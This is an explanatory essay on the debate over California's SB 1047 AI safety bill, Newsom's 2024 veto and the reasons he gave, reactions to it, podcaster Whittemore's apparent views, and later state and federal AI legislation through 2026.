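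In their second letter, Lofgren and Eshoo proposed controlling the physical tools needed to make such weapons. They argued that a California law could not stop someone from releasing, in another state, a model that Californians could download. The physical controls make sense for biology but would do nothing against a cyberattack on a power grid. The point about other states holds only for developers with no business in California, whom the bill could not have reached.

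The eight members predicted "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". Lofgren cited Meta, which had recently decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. Wiener answered that similar predictions about California's privacy law had proved false. The Meta example also fits SB 1047 poorly, because a company that kept one model out of California while doing other business in the state would still have had to obey the law. It might have stopped publishing weights altogether, a possibility already at issue in the dispute over open-weight models.

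The best evidence on the direct cost of compliance came from Anthropic, which expected to pay it and thought the amended bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". Lofgren and Eshoo were more worried about small firms. They feared that if only a few giants had to comply, those giants would gain influence over the regulator and use it to protect their position. That can happen, but their suggested remedy, a way for small firms to meet the same requirements, would have imposed duties on small firms when the bill exempted nearly all of them.

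The two members also believed that the federal government should regulate AI. They had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal interference, but considered the national interest in AI too large for a state to act first. Wiener replied that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". Gandhi added that Congress could always override the state law with its own. Anthropic sided with Wiener because, although it thought such rules should in theory be federal, it doubted that Congress would act in time.

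### The charges of lobbying

According to the third-party notes, which are the only evidence for this part of the episode, safety advocates had accused the technology industry of wanting no regulation at all. The accusation that safety groups lobby heavily was a reply to that charge.

Both charges had some basis. Wiener told Lofgren that several companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the other AI bills he had listed. KQED reported that the industry had "rallied" Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi to help defeat the bill, and Gandhi thought the members' letter repeated industry talking points. Lofgren and Eshoo attributed their view to fifteen committee hearings since 2019 that dealt with AI risks and to advice from the committee's own scientists, engineers and lawyers, so they could have agreed with the industry without taking their opinions from it.

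On the other side, Fortune reported in July that Open Philanthropy, which has well-known ties to effective altruism, financed the Center for AI Safety. The center's head, Dan Hendrycks, also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Musk wrote on X that California "should probably pass" the bill, according to a news story reposted by iSideWith, although xAI was building large models of its own.

### The 31 August episode

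Both houses had passed the bill by the time Whittemore returned to it. Senator Scott Wiener's office reported a Senate vote of 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. That is a better source than the wiki that gives 30. Pelosi still opposed the bill, as KQED reported in *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*.

The episode mainly covered two agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic would share advanced models with the US government before release. The AI Daily Brief's show notes mention SB 1047 as part of the "ongoing debates around AI regulation" and list reactions from experts and entrepreneurs among the episode's contents.

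Unlike the agreements, SB 1047 left testing to the companies and their auditors. But the agreements applied to only two developers, both of which already had safety plans, while the bill would also have covered companies that had none. The agreements were also relevant to the missing standards, because Amodei had told Newsom ten days earlier that NIST's AI Safety Institute would probably develop guidance from its work with companies such as Anthropic, and that California could then use it. No recording, transcript or note shows whether Whittemore drew any of these comparisons, or what he said about Anthropic's position in either episode.

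## The veto and Whittemore's own assessment

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on Sunday, 29 September 2024, and explained his decision in a short message to the State Senate. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the whole message on his blog and answered it almost paragraph by paragraph. Newsom conceded to the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that there must be safety protocols, and that the state might have to go ahead without Congress, which Lofgren and Eshoo had advised against. He objected to the criteria that determined which models the bill covered.

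### Newsom's reasons

SB 1047 regulated models based on the cost and computing needed to build them. Newsom asked whether regulation should instead depend on a system's "actual risks". He thought the bill's approach could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. The bill also did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, yet it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Newsom wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He did not define the phrase, but pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was writing and to risk studies by his own agencies.

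In the press release *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that by this account the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The two criticisms are more compatible than he made them sound. A size threshold can miss a small model that helps run an electricity grid and still cover a huge one that answers customers' questions about refunds, while a rule that sorted systems by risk would cover the first and exempt the second.

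The refund example is a poor objection to SB 1047, though. Mowshowitz replied that the bill restricted only the release of unsafe models, not functions. A shop that ran a chatbot on a covered model would have had no duties under the bill. He overstated this by adding that after release "you're in the clear", since the developer would still have faced yearly audits and had to report safety incidents. But those duties would have applied whether or not anyone used the model for refunds.

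Newsom's argument about small models was stronger. Ashwinee Panda, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expected dangerous capabilities to appear in them as more people copied the big laboratories' use of distillation, which is training a small model on the output of a large one. The compute threshold would miss most such models. That is a reason to add a rule for small models, but it doesn't explain why large ones should have none in the meantime. Newsom also offered no evidence that the bill would have made people less careful. The journalist Kelsey Piper saw good reason to treat the most expensive models differently, to keep barriers low for start-ups and small businesses.

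The point about deployment revived the summer's dispute between Ng, who wanted the law to govern applications, and the four professors. Newsom's position was close to Ng's. Newsom's message does not answer Mowshowitz's argument that regulating applications could not prevent catastrophes. Mowshowitz thought people could quickly adapt a capable general model to almost any purpose, and that nobody could enforce a list of forbidden uses once its weights were public.

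Mowshowitz also predicted that rules on how AI is used would burden the small firms and academics that SB 1047 left alone. One of his examples was AB 2013, which Newsom had just signed. From 2026, it requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a summary of the training data, including whether any of it is copyrighted. It exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but not small developers or open-weight models. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, shared the worry and noted that companies seeking state contracts already had to document all their uses of generative AI.

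Neither side argued well about evidence. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis, because leading AI experts had helped to write it. Their expertise made their forecasts worth hearing, but they were still forecasts. A state that refuses to wait for a catastrophe has to legislate on incomplete evidence, and Newsom did not describe any finding that would have satisfied him.

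### Reactions to the veto

Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" and said that companies building extremely powerful AI now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". The second claim was roughly true of rules written to prevent catastrophes, but too sweeping in general, because Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days and negligence law still applied. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thought the debate had made developers more aware that they already had to take reasonable care.

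Wiener's complaint about timing was fairer. He said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while the legislature could still change the bill. He promised to work with the experts Newsom had asked to help develop "responsible guardrails". One of them was Fei-Fei Li, who had attacked the bill in August and whose company had funding from a16z. Mowshowitz took her appointment as a sign that a16z had got its way.

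Pelosi welcomed the veto and thanked Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate". The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage noticed that this hardly fit Newsom's message. Newsom had criticised the bill for leaving out small models, while Pelosi was thanking him for protecting the people who build them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the final bill imperfect but "a promising first step", and said he was glad that Newsom also wanted to find the right rules.

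Mowshowitz used share prices to judge whether the bill had threatened the industry. On 17 September, soon after news of Newsom's worry about a "chilling effect", the bill's chances on the betting site Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 percent. Shares of the big AI companies moved little then or on the first trading day after the veto. Mowshowitz concluded that investors did not expect the bill to have a substantial effect on AI in general.

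That conclusion holds only for large effects. If investors thought the law would take 4 percent off the value of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, a 26-point fall in the bill's chances should have raised the shares by about 1 percent. A rise that small is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. So the prices are good evidence against predictions of ruin, but investors could still have expected a moderate cost. The prices can't show much about start-ups, which have no publicly traded shares.

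### Why Newsom vetoed it

Few of the commentators Mowshowitz read believed that Newsom had vetoed the bill because it was too narrow. Mowshowitz found one, Ball, who took at least some of the veto message at face value. Mowshowitz proposed three other explanations: Newsom feared for the industry, the industry had lobbied him successfully, or he was thinking of running for president. Piper accused Newsom of being "in the pocket of lobbyists". Teri Olle, whose organisation Economic Security California Action co-sponsored the bill, blamed the "enduring power and influence" of the technology industry.

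CSET's *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation, SB 1047* presented Newsom's reasons as his own, and attributed to observers the view that lobbying by technology and venture capital firms, and opposition from California's members of Congress, had been key factors. The lobbying certainly took place, but the claim that it decided the veto is an inference, and none of these commentators produced a document or a witness to support it.

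Newsom openly stated one of his supposedly hidden motives, concern for the industry. He had spoken publicly of a chilling effect, and he wrote in the veto message that the bill might end up "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", though he gave this less space than the argument about small models. He doesn't seem to have been following the voters. In an AI Policy Institute poll that used a question Ball had helped to word, 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, though most people had probably given it little thought.

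The best evidence about Newsom's motives came a year later, when he signed SB 53, Wiener's transparency law for frontier developers. Like SB 1047, it is a law about "large developers", the term used in the heading of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). If a law confined to the biggest models gives false security, so does this one. Newsom may have changed his mind after his working group reported, but it is hard to believe that the focus on size was his only reason for vetoing SB 1047.

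### The 1 October episode

Whittemore reported the veto two days later, under the title *Newsom Vetoes SB-1047, Sending Controversial AI Regulation Fight National*. In the show notes, he described "both disappointment and celebration across the tech world". Supporters saw a missed opportunity for oversight, wording close to Wiener's, while critics thought the bill would have stifled innovation. Whittemore then asked what would come next for AI regulation in the United States.

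The notes contain nothing about small models, false security or high-risk settings, so only the audio could show what Whittemore thought of Newsom's reasons, or whether he believed them.

### What Whittemore thought

The forecast of a national fight is the opinion most safely attributed to Whittemore, because he published it in a title and repeated it in his show notes. He seems to have held it for some time, since third-party notes on the Pelosi episode of The AI Daily Brief, dated 21 August, already describe the bill as a precursor to a national discussion, which would follow the presidential election in November.

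The same notes include a more general idea, that arguing over legislation educates people politically and leads to better policy. The note-taker did not record whose idea it was, but it is probably Whittemore's. It comes after both camps' arguments, in a passage on wider implications before the outline closes with the importance of "nuanced debate", and a host often speaks for himself at that point in an episode. The outline's early description of the bill as "light-touch" may only repeat the four professors' letter.

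Whittemore had called the argument "problematic" in his 9 August title, and the show notes contain no explanation of the word. He may have valued public debate about the bill and still found this debate confused or bad-tempered. He may also have meant that the bill itself was flawed, or that a single state should not be settling the matter.

Either a supporter or an opponent of SB 1047 could have held all of these opinions. The written record does not show Whittemore backing or opposing the bill at any point between August and October 2024.

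A later episode better shows how he handles such subjects because a full transcript exists. In *The Coming AI Rules Battle* (The AI Daily Brief, 23 March 2026), Whittemore discussed a White House plan for a national AI law that would override state laws. He mentioned neither SB 1047 nor SB 53. Most of the episode covers polls, the plan's contents, and reactions from Republicans, Democrats and policy analysts. He ended by calling the plan "the beginning of a much bigger conversation", much as he seems to have ended the Pelosi episode.

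Whittemore gave opinions, often introduced with "I think" or something similar. He wanted "a mass-scale nationwide upskilling effort" and thought the White House had no idea what its promises on training would mean in practice. He pointed out that the wording of one poll question made its result very likely. He warned that "an overly heavy-handed version" of a proposed New York bill letting people sue over legal or medical advice from chatbots "could be extremely damaging", because many people use AI to understand their diagnoses and medical bills.

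That warning does not show that Whittemore opposed SB 1047 in 2024. The New York proposal restricted an everyday use of AI, which SB 1047 did not, and it resembles the rules Mowshowitz feared would follow the veto. Whittemore's discussion of the White House's wish to avoid creating a new federal regulator is more relevant to SB 1047, which would have set up a state board. He called this one of the plan's more interesting proposals and explained in his own words the argument that AI will affect every field, so existing agencies should each learn to deal with it. Whether he agreed is unclear even from the transcript, and an outline like the one of the Pelosi episode is much more likely to blur the difference between explaining an argument and accepting it.

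### The forecast of a national fight

People had seen SB 1047 as a possible blueprint for national legislation, according to MPR News' *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley* (2024), but the next important law on frontier AI came from California again. This was SB 53, which AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called a "weaker sequel". It draws on the report that Newsom commissioned after the veto, as Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* explained, and it leaves out SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto and presented it as a way to "boost innovation and protect public safety" in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). In September 2026 he signed further AI safety bills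 that OpenAI and Anthropic supported, according to *Newsom signs AI safety bills backed by Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) from Byoviral, a news digest that cites Politico.

Whittemore was still right that a national fight was coming, though much of it has been about whether states may regulate AI at all. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1, according to the lawyer Lily Li's *California Sets National AI Policy*. That December President Trump signed an order that relied on lawsuits and funding cuts to oppose such laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Order Sets Up Fight Over State Laws* (2025). Wiener called it "outrageous" to forbid states to act while Washington did nothing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* reported. State laws caused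 this conflict, not Newsom's veto, and SB 1047 would have been an obvious target if he had signed it.

Congress has since taken up some of the bill's ideas. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and stop states from regulating AI model development for three years. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. SB 1047 also included a duty of care, but would not have let officials block a release without going to court. Neither draft had become law by early December, when Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork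 of state laws to outlast the midterm elections and thought a federal standard possible.
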